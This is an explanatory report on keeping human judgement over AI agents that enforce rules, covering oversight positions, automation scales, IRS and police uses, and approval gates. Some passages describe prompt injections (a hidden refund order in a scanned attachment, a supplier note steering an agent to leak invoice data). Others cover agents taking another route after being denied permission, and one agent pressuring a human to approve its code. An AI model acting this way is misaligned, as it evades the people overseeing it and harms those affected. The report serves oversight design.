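# Human-centric AI design: keeping human judgement and control over AI agents that enforce rules

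## Agents, enforcement and the positions a person can take

Human-centric AI design means building AI systems that people can still direct, observe and correct. This is hard to do in enforcement, the work of applying rules to particular people. Tax authorities use software to select returns for audit, police forces to flag suspects, payment companies to block accounts and transfers, and security teams to cut infected machines off from a network. Much of this software only produces a score or an alert and leaves the next steps to an official or analyst. AI agents can carry out those steps too, so the organisations that run them have to decide where in the process to place a person and what that person can still change.

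### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking several actions through software or devices, without a person directing each step. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the shift to agents as one from systems that answer to systems that act. In fraud control, for example, a scoring model takes the details of a payment, returns a fraud score such as 0.93, and stops. An agent can start from the same score, look up the account's earlier payments, compare the phone used with phones from past fraud cases, write to the account holder, freeze the account and file a case note, all in a sequence that no programmer specified.

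Checking an agent is therefore different from checking a score. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseers of older predictive systems had a single output to judge and mainly had to establish whether it was correct. An agent produces a long series of intermediate steps, faster than anyone can properly read them. The error may be in one of these steps, such as a query with the wrong parameters or a report that hides a failed step.

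*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes an agent's output, decision and action, and calls for a separate control on each. For example, the language model, which generates the agent's text, produces the output "suspend this account". A planning component then makes the decision to adopt those words as the next step. The action is a software call, made with credentials that work on the real account system, that freezes the account. The running example is an Indian revenue department with three agents that handle citizens' grievances. One scanned attachment contains text, invisible to people but legible to the model, that orders a refund of 5,000 rupees. The first agent summarises the attachment faithfully, the second drafts a closure based on the summary, and the third can issue refunds. No component has a bug, but the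 refund is about to be paid without any official having decided to pay it.

### Enforcement in five steps

Enforcement means applying a rule, with a consequence, to a particular person, account or machine. It has five steps: detecting a breach, investigating, deciding, imposing a penalty and reviewing it.

A payment company might use an agent to suspend accounts suspected of fraud. A nine-day-old account receives fourteen transfers from strangers in one afternoon and sends the money on within minutes, and the agent detects the pattern. It investigates by pulling the login records and complaints from two of the senders. A person or a system must then decide whether the account belongs to a money mule, who passes on stolen funds, or to a student collecting for a group holiday. The company acts by suspending the account. When the account holder objects, the company reviews the case and lifts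 the suspension if it was a mistake.

The steps do not always come in this order. A company that waits for a full investigation may find the money gone, so it may freeze the account first and investigate during the freeze. Such a freeze is an interim measure, a temporary and reversible action that lasts until a person decides.

### In, on and over the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system observes, acts and observes again. The fraud agent reads transactions, freezes an account and reads the transactions that follow. Human oversight adds a second cycle around the first. In the model from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), overseers monitor the system, assess risks against the goals of oversight and decide whether to intervene.

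With a **human in the loop**, the action happens only after a person approves it. The fraud agent gathers the evidence and prepares the suspension. A reviewer, the person who approves, watches or checks the system's actions, reads the evidence and confirms the suspension. Until then the account works as usual, so stolen money can still leave it.

With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it. For example, an agent suspends an account within seconds, and a reviewer sees the suspension on screen and lifts it if it looks wrong. This stops stolen money from being moved, but it also freezes an innocent customer's money until the reviewer notices the mistake.

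With a **human over the loop**, a person sets the system's goals, limits and conditions for escalation (referring a case to a person) before it acts, and revises them afterwards. The head of the fraud team might allow the agent to freeze any account for up to 24 hours, except accounts that receive wages, and require it to escalate any case where the balance exceeds a set sum. Once a month, the team head reads the logs and complaints and changes the limits.

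If the reviewer steps away, suspensions stop when the reviewer is in the loop but all go through when the reviewer is on the loop. Baum and Laux (2026) build a taxonomy on this difference in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. As *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises it, a person in the loop is constitutive, because the process yields no output without them. A person on the loop is corrective, because they stand outside the default causal chain but can prevent, modify or override its result. On this account, only the corrective person oversees anything in the strict sense. A reviewer who must approve every suspension is part of the process that produces suspensions, so somebody else would have to oversee the whole process.

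The time between actions often determines which position a person can take. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends human approval for discrete actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and human supervision where people may decide too slowly.

Writers use these terms differently. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) argues that in many systems labelled "human in the loop", a human makes the decisions and the AI is in the loop. An analyst who opens cases alone and consults a fraud score is an example. Baum and Laux count limits set in advance as a form of "on the loop", and periodic review after the fact as "on the loop" with a delay. The positions attach to roles, and one person can hold several. For example, an analyst who approves a suspension in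 the morning may help rewrite the agent's limits in the afternoon.

### Where the terms come from

The oldest root is supervisory control, a concept from engineering research on undersea vehicles, aircraft and power plants. The name rests on an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send summaries back. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, apply this to machines: one or more operators set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer runs the control loop through its own sensors and effectors. The supervisor has five functions:

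- plan what the system should do;
- instruct the computer;
- monitor the automatic operation and make small adjustments;
- intervene where necessary;
- learn from the experience in order to plan better.

Sheridan's later account, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), adds diagnosing problems as a sixth. The simplest case in the 1984 report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" while the doors are closing automatically.

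A person on the loop monitors and intervenes. A person over the loop plans, instructs and learns, and Baum and colleagues argue that with AI agents most of the substance of supervision moves to this second role. Attention drifts during long periods of watching, and the more a process runs by itself, the less a supervisor can monitor it without losing the benefit of automation. Baum and colleagues trace the recent phrase "human over the loop" to a five-way taxonomy by Singh and Szajnfarber.

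Sheridan's list does not treat approval of single actions as a separate item. Mitchell and colleagues connect the idea of a person authorising consequential actions with the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons into three groups. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input. The report quotes the US Air Force, which already expected people to move from "in" the loop to "on" it. A 2012 US Defense Department directive used the term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for the middle group, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted when it compared the two vocabularies.

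*Losing Humanity* also discusses C-RAM, a US system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its operator has about half a second to override it, according to the military analyst Peter Singer, and few operators will challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a person on the loop, if that person's supervision was too limited to matter. The same reasoning applies outside weapons. A reviewer who has a stop button but sees forty suspensions a second is not meaningfully supervising the agent that issues them.

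The European Union adopted this vocabulary in April 2019, in ethics guidelines from an expert group that Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, describes as an independent body set up by the European Commission. Human agency and oversight is one of the guidelines' seven requirements. An Austrian government portal's summary, *AI Ethics Guidelines*, lists three approaches to it: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. A person in command oversees all of the system's activity and decides whether and when to use it. This role is wider than "over the loop", which takes the decision to deploy as given. The Commission presented the guidelines in a communication, "Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence", reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2019)168* (2019). The EU's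 AI Act later made human oversight of high-risk systems a legal requirement.

### Levels of automation and Shneiderman's two dimensions

The engineers Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a ten-level scale to measure how much a machine does by itself. The scale became a standard reference. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reprints it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to argue against it, calling it "mind-limiting". The right-hand column below applies the scale to the fraud agent.

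| Level | What the computer does | The fraud agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An analyst searches the transactions by hand |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists every measure available against the account |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists the two or three that fit |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends suspension |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if a person approves | It suspends after the analyst confirms |
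| 6 | Leaves a limited time for a veto, then acts | It suspends in ten minutes unless the analyst objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It suspends and notifies the analyst |
| 8 | Acts, and informs only on request | The analyst learns of the suspension by looking it up |
| 9 | Acts, and selects what to report | The analyst sees only the cases it passes on |
| 10 | Acts without regard to any person | The analyst has no part |

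Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop, and level 6 to one form of a human on the loop. The scale has no level for a human over the loop, because it describes how a person and a machine handle a single decision and leaves out limits set in advance.

The scale also gives a whole system a single number. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead splits automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A fraud system can then be rated almost fully automatic for reading transactions and largely manual for closing accounts.

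Shneiderman's complaint goes further. On any such ladder, more automation means less human control, and designers come to believe that they must pick a point between the two. Shneiderman instead draws automation and human control as separate axes, and holds that designers should often aim high on both. A pump for pain relief after surgery illustrates the four corners:

- A plain morphine drip gives a fixed dose, with little automation and little control.
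- A pump that sets doses from body sensors is more automated, but the sensors cannot assess how much pain the patient feels.
- A pump with a trigger puts the patient in control, and a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses guards against overdose.
- The design Shneiderman prefers keeps the trigger, adjusts the dose to the patient and the disease, explains its limits to the patient, and reports to a hospital control centre that watches hundreds of pumps.

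A payment system in the preferred corner would have an agent that screens every account and freezes some, analysts who see the evidence behind each freeze and can undo it in one step, and customers who can confirm a payment themselves.

Shneiderman does not want high human control everywhere. Airbags and pacemakers must act before anyone could intervene, so they need very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. Too much automation and too much human control are both dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX manual did not describe the plane's automatic flight-control system to pilots, and they were not trained to switch it off. People with unchecked control also make deadly mistakes, which is why an aircraft's reverse thrusters engage only once a sensor in the landing gear registers the ground. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls these two failures over-automation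 and over-control. As an example of over-automation, *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can react, leaving the trader's authority meaningless.

Shneiderman supports the two axes with design examples rather than experiments, and lists objective measures of control and autonomy as work still to do. Many of the examples also favour the thesis. The person who sets a thermostat usually sits in the room it heats, whereas in enforcement an analyst controls the agent and an account holder lives with its errors. Baum and colleagues raise the stronger objection that if a person has to intervene in each of an agent's actions, the agent loses the autonomy that was the reason for using it. More control over single actions therefore still means less autonomy. Shneiderman's claim is more convincing for kinds of control that do not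 take up a reviewer's time at every action, such as limits, visible evidence and an easy way to undo actions.

### Different positions at different steps

People combined these positions long before AI agents existed. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, an extreme abnormality triggers the emergency safeguards electronically, and operators take the follow-up actions. Operators handle less threatening failures entirely themselves. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a similar mix for AI agents, in which an organisation chooses the degree of autonomy for each class of task, lets reversible actions run within a budget, and has a person review irreversible actions before they run.

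A fraud agent needs people in different positions at different stages of its work. During detection, it reads too many transactions for a person to approve each reading, and a false flag does the customer little harm as long as it remains only a flag. A person over the loop can therefore set the thresholds. Investigation is more intrusive because the agent may pull location data or write to the customer's employer, so the limits should name the records it may open and the people it may contact. Whether fourteen transfers are theft or holiday money depends on context that the payment data may not contain. If the consequence is permanent closure of the account, a reviewer in the loop can ask the customer first, and a few hours' delay does little harm once the account is frozen.

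The freeze itself has to happen fast, so a person on the loop fits better there, with the power to lift the freeze and a time limit on it in case nobody reviews it. How reversible a freeze is depends on more than the account system. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that a recalled e-mail may already have been read. Similarly, a company can lift a suspension after four days but cannot undo a rent payment that failed on the second day. Which actions may run without approval should therefore depend on what the account is for as well as on whether the software has an undo function.

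At review, the account holder's objection goes to a person who can restore the account, preferably not the reviewer who approved the closure. If the same mistake turns up in many objections, the person over the loop has grounds to change the thresholds at the first step.

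## What agents do at each step of enforcement, and what human judgement adds

Most enforcement software in public agencies still sorts and scores cases, and agencies have only begun to add AI agents. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, is a well-documented example. In March 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the IRS's AI. It counts 126 active uses in June 2025, 77 of them still in development, compared with the 10 that the IRS had reported in August 2022. Of the 126, 59 were for the agency's internal work, 24 were for serving taxpayers, and 43 were for finding fraud and other non-compliance. Only 18 of those 43 were in operation.

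### Detecting and investigating

In the detection step, IRS software searches large volumes of tax returns and fraud reports for the riskiest or most unusual. In most cases the software produces a risk score or recommends an audit, and an official reads the result and decides whether to go ahead. The official can consider explanations that the return does not contain. For example, a rule that flags every restaurant whose reported income halves in a year treats an owner who is hiding cash the same as one who lost business because roadworks closed the street.

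Officials also produce the data that the models learn from. IRS staff told GAO that with fewer enforcement staff, the agency will do fewer audits and learn less about which returns were wrong. It may then be unable to retrain its models when a new tax law changes how people file. One official said the agency might not deploy a model for ranking returns, because nobody would be left to audit the returns it ranked.

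Other regulators use AI in much the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, uses machine learning to spot suspicious filings and insider trading. At the time, the Environmental Protection Agency was only experimenting with software that chooses which facilities to inspect. Karanicolas wrote the report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, but it does not necessarily represent the Conference's view.

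Police forces have used licence plate readers, facial recognition and video analysis for years. The software can now get through more material, according to Watford (2026) in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*. Police use AI to search body-camera footage, surveillance video, jail calls and case files, and it can search hours of footage in minutes. *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (News From The States, 2026) reports that police in Cape May County, New Jersey, turned to AI for clues in the decades-old disappearance of an 11-year-old boy. Elsewhere in the state, a growing network of AI-powered cameras tracks pedestrians and drivers in Trenton, and officers in several towns rely on AI to draft incident reports.

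Police use these systems daily, but that doesn't show that the systems work well. A draft report made from a recording contains only what the camera and microphone picked up. The officer has to add what happened off camera and correct transcription errors before signing the report as a first-hand account. A tired officer may not look for what is missing if the draft reads smoothly.

The IRS's Criminal Investigation unit also uses AI, including a chatbot that explains cryptocurrency transactions to its staff and several tools from contractors that gather online information to build criminal cases. An investigator still has to judge whether a post was a joke, whether two accounts with the same name belong to one person, and whether the suspicion justifies looking further into someone's life.

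### Deciding, penalising and reviewing

An IRS audit burdens the taxpayer even if it finds nothing, so an official may decline a high-scoring case, for example because last year's audit already settled the same question.

The IRS began introducing AI agents in November 2025, after GAO's count. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* reports that the agency is introducing Agentforce, from the software company Salesforce, in its Office of Chief Counsel, Taxpayer Advocate service and Office of Appeals. The agents are meant to summarise and search case files. Paul Tatum, a Salesforce executive, said they may not make final decisions or pay out money, but he was describing his company's product at launch, so his statement is little evidence of how officials will use it.

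Even if the limit holds, it covers only the end of the process. An appeals officer who reads a two-page summary instead of a 200-page file bases the decision on what the summary includes. In Darapaneni and colleagues' grievance example from India, the agent that wrote the summary had no power to pay a refund either.

Full automation from detection to penalty exists mainly in traffic enforcement. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) describes how a red-light camera photographs a car, software looks up the registered owner, and a machine prints and posts the ticket. A person may give the case a cursory look. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, forecasts that AI agents will go further. They could watch street cameras and issue citations, and in time choose which laws to enforce, how, and against whom.

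Online platforms have automated another penalty, the removal of content. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports an audience member's complaint that software matching YouTube uploads with copyrighted material often took down entirely legitimate videos. Matching a film clip is a technical task, but whether a critic may show it depends on what the critic uses it for. The conference moderator, Harry Surden, concluded that appealing a removal should be as easy as requesting one.

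At review, the IRS has software that analyses past appeals to improve later audits and appeals. Unlike this software, a human appeals officer can accept a fact that nobody asked about earlier and change the result for the individual taxpayer.

### Records and staff at the IRS

An agency must know that it uses a tool before anyone can decide where an official should check the tool's output. GAO found that 62 entries in the IRS's AI inventory each had at least one fault. More than a quarter of all entries omitted the benefit the agency expected, and nearly a tenth omitted whether the tool was active or what stage it had reached.

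One entry covered a tool the IRS had built to select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units later used it to select returns for audits aimed at non-compliance. IRS officials defended the single entry because all the uses had a similar goal. GAO disagreed because the units deal with different groups of taxpayers and each use may carry its own risks. A mistaken selection in a research sample distorts a statistic and also puts someone through an audit. A tool that keeps picking the wrong people does more harm as more units adopt it.

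The inventory left out all of the Criminal Investigation tools. Officials in that unit told GAO that the reporting rules had been unclear about commercial products. They also worried about revealing sensitive information outside law enforcement. They have since made plans to add seven entries.

Staff cuts made these gaps harder to close. According to Axios, the IRS shrank from about 100,000 employees to 75,000 during 2025. Its research and analytics unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI, and the team that oversees AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contractors. That team stopped its quality reviews of inventory entries in early 2025. In March 2025 the IRS also suspended central review of new AI uses and left oversight to the business units. A February 2026 policy restored independent expert review for high-impact uses. The IRS also accepted all eight of GAO's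 recommendations.

GAO's audit covered the inventory, staffing and management of AI. It confirms that the IRS designed most of its enforcement tools to leave the decision with an official, but it does not establish how often officials disagree with a score or how often they are right when they do.

### Rules need interpretation

Defenders of human judgement make four arguments, and the one backed by an experiment is about interpretation. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested it with speed limits, which look like the easiest law to turn into code. They gave 52 programmers the speed readings from a car on an hour-long commute and the speed limits along the route. Each programmer worked alone to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading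 above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog.

Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the set-up in more detail. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task. The speed data came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". They also wrote a detailed specification for other programmers and had a computer scientist and a lawyer check it.

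The programs differed because the law leaves open questions that a police officer rarely has to answer. An officer with a speed gun measures a car's speed once, but a sensor in the car measures it continuously, so the programmer has to decide when one offence ends and the next begins. Suppose a car stays 4 mph over the limit for ten seconds and the sensor takes one reading a second. One program issues ten tickets, and another treats the ten seconds as a single offence. A third issues none because it allows a tolerance of 5 to 10 mph, as most officers do. Hartzog and colleagues later reported that a typical driver could collect more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route where the police stationed two cars at most.

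The researchers later asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs. The programmers said no, though one then agreed on the condition that she could build in an exception for herself.

In this experiment, discretion passed from police officers to programmers who had no training in law and no authority to decide what counts as an offence. The researchers therefore advised against leaving such choices to outside contractors. They recommended careful specification, rigorous testing, a body to set standards for automated enforcement, and code that the public can examine.

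However, no police officers judged the same drive, so the experiment cannot show whether officers would have agreed with each other any better. It also used only one commute, and the programmers were students. It supports the claim that somebody with authority has to settle what the law means before the software runs, which a person over the loop can do, but it does not show that a person has to look at each ticket.

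AI agents also weaken the argument. The students had to make every choice in advance, but an agent built on a language model can read the statute and the circumstances of each case. Kolt notes that some US federal judges already use AI to research case law and draft opinions. If software can interpret rules, the argument for officials depends less on their skill and more on their authority, because the legislature gave them the power to interpret the law.

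### Exceptions and mercy

People sometimes break a rule for a good reason. Many criminal laws allow a defence of necessity when breaking the law prevents a greater harm, for example when a driver speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital. A speed sensor records only the speed, so even if a designer writes an exception for medical emergencies, someone still has to enter the fact that there was an emergency.

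Hartzog and colleagues describe cases where the record is misleading. A robotic car slides through a stop sign on snow and records a stop because its wheels have stopped turning. A repair crew forgets to take down an electronic construction sign, and cars that read it drive along a motorway at 15 mph. In the speeding experiment, the car went over the speed limit on hills even though the driver had set the cruise control to exactly the limit.

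Practical Ethics distinguishes two complaints about algorithmic enforcement. An algorithm may get a fact wrong, or it may get every fact right and still punish someone whom it would be better to leave alone. Better sensors can reduce errors of fact, but they can't determine whether a driver who was 3 mph over the limit on a steep hill deserves a penalty. Legislators may also have set strict rules on the assumption that the police would catch only some offenders and excuse others, so the same rule becomes harsher if a machine catches everyone.

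Legislators can change the wording to add a tolerance of 5 mph, a warning for a first offence or a lower fine, any of which would apply to everybody. Such changes deal well with the problem of the steep hill but badly with that of the hospital, since nobody can list every good excuse in advance. The argument from mercy therefore supports having a person who can hear from the driver, though that person need not see the thousands of cases in which the driver has nothing to add.

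### Reasons from someone answerable

When the state takes away a person's money or liberty, it owes them an explanation, and someone must be able to answer for the decision. Calo and Citron's *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes US benefits systems that cut, denied or ended payments without explanation, in breach of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Programmers had built wrong rules into the systems, more often through inattention than on purpose. People could hardly challenge the results because the systems kept no audit trail showing the reasons for them. Australian welfare recipients had similar difficulties under Robodebt, a scheme that used averaged income to demand repayment of debts, many of which did not exist.

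Better software solves part of this problem, because an agent can log every record it opens and write a letter in plain language. But the letter may not give the real reason for the decision, since a language model can write a convincing justification for freezing an account even if that justification had nothing to do with the freeze. And if the account holder replies that the agent confused two people with the same name, someone must have the power to say that the agency was wrong, and must face consequences if the agency keeps making mistakes.

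Putting an official's name on the letter is not enough to achieve this. Karanicolas calls the usual remedy, a human in the loop, unsatisfactory because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. Publishing information about a system makes an agency accountable only if the public can use that information to change what the agency does. Karanicolas also observes that policies require systems to be "fair" and "explainable" without defining either word well enough to test whether a system complies.

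The reasons people give for their decisions can also be misleading. A police officer can give a lawful reason for every stop, such as a broken tail light, and still stop mainly drivers of one race. In that case, a complete log may be less misleading than the officer's account. The argument about reasons is therefore strongest as a case for requiring both a record of what the software did and an official who has read it and can reverse the outcome.

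### Officials who can refuse

The argument that officials limit abuse of power is more about the government than about individual cases. Law enforcement has always needed many people, and those people can refuse an order, delay it or report it to a newspaper. If AI agents do the work instead, a ruler needs the cooperation of only the few people who control the agents.

Kolt warns that agents working faster than people and on a larger scale could allow "perfect enforcement", in which even the smallest offence brings a penalty. At present, authorities detect and punish only some offences because human organisations have limited capacity. Under perfect enforcement, citizens could no longer resist an unjust law through civil disobedience, and might be punished before they could challenge the law in court. Power would pass to those who direct the agents. Kolt names AI companies, which could have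 laws enforced or ignored to suit their business, and authoritarian governments, which could suppress dissent. The argument is about agents more capable than today's, and Kolt does not examine how often human officials actually obstruct such enforcement.

The IRS's history supplies evidence on both sides. In 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of supporters of President Nixon's election opponent and wanted the agency to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. In the same years, however, staff in a special IRS unit carried out their assignment to collect files on thousands of political activists and organisations. The agency closed the unit only in 1973.

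Refusal worked in the Walters case because the commissioner knew what the list was for and had a superior who agreed with him. Many officials have neither. An auditor who receives a ranked list of returns sees the scores but not the reasons for them, and could audit political opponents without noticing. Automating detection can therefore make it harder for officials to refuse at every later step, even if a person still makes each decision. Letting auditors or an independent inspector see how the software selects its targets would remedy this.

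Officials must also be able to keep their jobs after they refuse, because the check they provide is weaker if they can easily be dismissed. GAO reports that in the first months of 2025 the IRS fired probationary employees and put senior people who worked on AI on leave. GAO does not connect these departures with any refusal, but they indicate how quickly a government can change who holds a post.

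Kolt discusses agents that treat the law as binding on themselves, and such an agent might refuse an unlawful order. But the people who control it can retrain it or replace it with another model, and a single change then affects every copy. To make 10,000 officials carry out the same order, a government has to persuade, frighten or replace many of them, and some of them will reveal what it is doing.

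Refusal is thus a real but unreliable check, and officials can misuse it to protect their friends or to block lawful policy. It matters most where the state picks its targets and where it uses force, as in arrests, seizures and prosecutions. The chance that an official might refuse is a poor reason to have a person approve parking fines, which few governments have used to silence an opposition.

### The case for automatic enforcement

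All four arguments assume that officials use their judgement reasonably well. Location data from Lyft, a ride-hailing company, offer a way to check this for speeding, because they record drivers' speeds and the limit at each place. According to the summary in marojejian's *Location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), a study in *Science* used these data to compare white and minority drivers in Florida. The two groups drove alike, but at the same speeds the police were 33% more likely to cite minority drivers for speeding, and their fines were 34% higher.

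This is strong evidence, because it rules out the usual explanation that one group drives faster. It also concerns the same offence as the programmers' experiment. The discretion that spares a driver who is 4 mph over the limit also spares white drivers more often. A camera that issues a fixed fine at 10 mph over the limit would have allowed neither difference.

Automatic enforcement can also prevent harm. New York City deployed 2,000 speed cameras between 2014 and 2023, and an evaluation using data on 700,000 collisions and 18 million tickets found persistent reductions in crashes. Drivers slow down when they expect a penalty, and a penalty is less predictable when it depends on an officer who is sometimes absent and sometimes lenient. Hartzog and colleagues, who defend human discretion, accept that automation can reduce biased enforcement and hold everyone to a more consistent standard.

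Another advantage of code is that its decisions are easier to compare and test. In the programmers' experiment, the researchers could run every program on the same drive and see exactly where the programs disagreed, which nobody can do with 52 police officers on 52 different roads. Revealing a bias in police enforcement took data from a ride-hailing company, but a tester could have found the same bias in a program before its first day of use.

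This equal treatment has limits. A fixed threshold applies equally to every driver who passes a camera, but a city can still put most of its cameras in poor districts. A program that issues 500 tickets an hour to everyone also treats people equally, but the result is absurd. Models that learn from past audits or arrests may also reproduce the choices of the officials who made them.

The argument that automated enforcement is consistent applies less well to AI agents than to cameras. Hartzog and colleagues assume that the software always gives the same output for the same input. An agent built on a language model may word its search differently on a second run, find a different record and reach a different result. Kolt adds that many agents are likely to share a few models, so the same mistake could appear in several agencies at once. A flaw in a shared model could affect taxpayers, benefit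 claimants and drivers across the country, many more people than a biased officer affects on one patrol.

### Which steps to automate

Hartzog and colleagues propose that an agency that automates one part of enforcement should preserve human judgement in another, usually a later one. If cameras detect violations, people should review what they flag. If software determines guilt, a person should review the finding, and if software issues the penalty, a person should hear the appeal.

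The proposal is sensible, but an agency could comply formally without reviewing cases carefully. If new software flags ten times as many cases and the agency keeps the same number of reviewers, each case gets a tenth of the attention. The IRS official who doubted whether to deploy a model without auditors to follow it up was right to consider staffing before deployment.

For detection, evidence from both sides supports automation when an instrument can measure the offence. The Lyft data and the evidence from New York's cameras support using a machine that measures every car the same way, and defenders of discretion lose little if officials still set the tolerance. The case for automation is much weaker when the task is picking out people. Watford describes a protest that a police drone films from above while traffic cameras and plate readers record faces and vehicles along the route. AI makes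 it easier to track down a participant long afterwards. No threshold makes that use fair, because the harm comes from the choice of whom to target.

Investigators can use AI for search, transcription and first drafts, as long as they can open the original recording or document. The police and IRS examples show that agencies find such tools useful, but provide little evidence of how often their output is misleading. A person should still decide whether to search someone's private records, for the reasons Kolt gives about power.

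At the deciding step, what software can do depends more on the type of question than on the type of agency. Software can establish that a car was travelling at 52 mph in a 40 mph zone, but the researchers who ran the speeding experiment doubted that it could determine culpability at all, including whether the driver was reckless. The same division applies to tax. A program can add up undeclared payments, but whether the taxpayer was careless or dishonest depends on what they knew, and the penalties for the two differ greatly.

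An agency can suitably automate small fixed fines if it first settles the questions that divided the programmers and publishes its answers. A speeding system could allow a tolerance of 5 mph, count one continuous stretch above the limit as one offence, and send the driver a photograph and a way to reach a person. Arrests, seizures and the loss of a benefit that someone lives on need an official to decide beforehand, because a later apology does not undo harm such as missed rent, and the power to refuse is most useful before that harm occurs.

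Neither side has evidence for removing people from review, but automation can make the reviewers fairer. The Lyft study found bias by comparing drivers who had gone at the same speed. A police force that records the speed of every car it stops could run a similar comparison each month, list the officers whose fines differ by race at equal speeds, and have a supervisor ask them why.

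## Approving each action before it happens

An approval gate puts a person in the loop. When the fraud agent proposes to close an account permanently, the software pauses and sends a reviewer a request describing the closure. If the reviewer approves, the software closes the account. If not, the account stays open and the agent has to do something else.

Most of the evidence on how well people review actions before approving them comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer and ask permission before running commands that could cause harm. Like someone who reviews account closures, the developer gets many requests, nearly all of them harmless, but one bad approval can do serious damage.

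### Where the gate can fail

The gate covers only actions that trigger a request, so someone has to list those actions in advance. If the list includes closing an account but omits reporting its holder to a database that other banks consult, the agent can take the more damaging action without approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of approval designs for agents, concludes that approval protects only the effects covered by the request. It also warns against skipping a request based on the agent's own account of where an instruction came from.

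Users often switch off permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, start in a mode that skips these requests. It also reports that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows the consequences in an analysis of 290 reports of incidents with agents. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the request gave the user too little information.

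Approval requests are often uninformative because they show a command but not its effect. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the external auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent later asks to send this file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

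The action that runs can also differ from the one the reviewer approved. A reviewer might approve closing one account, and the agent might then add every other account at the same address to the command. Hossain and colleagues therefore tie each approval to the exact action and check again if any detail changes.

Rejecting an action may not stop an agent from pursuing the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software professionals make permission decisions, reports that agents look for another route when somebody denies them permission. For example, an agent denied permission to close a customer's account could set the account's transfer limit to zero, which would have nearly the same effect on the customer. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent pressured a human to approve its code, but the human refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

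### Approval fatigue and automation bias

A complete request does not help if the reviewer approves it without reading it. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving many routine requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Both lead to wrong approvals, but they need different remedies. Fatigue builds up over a shift, so a break or a shorter queue can help. Automation bias can affect even a rested reviewer who reads the whole file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes it to people overlooking signs of an error or considering the machine's judgement better than their own.

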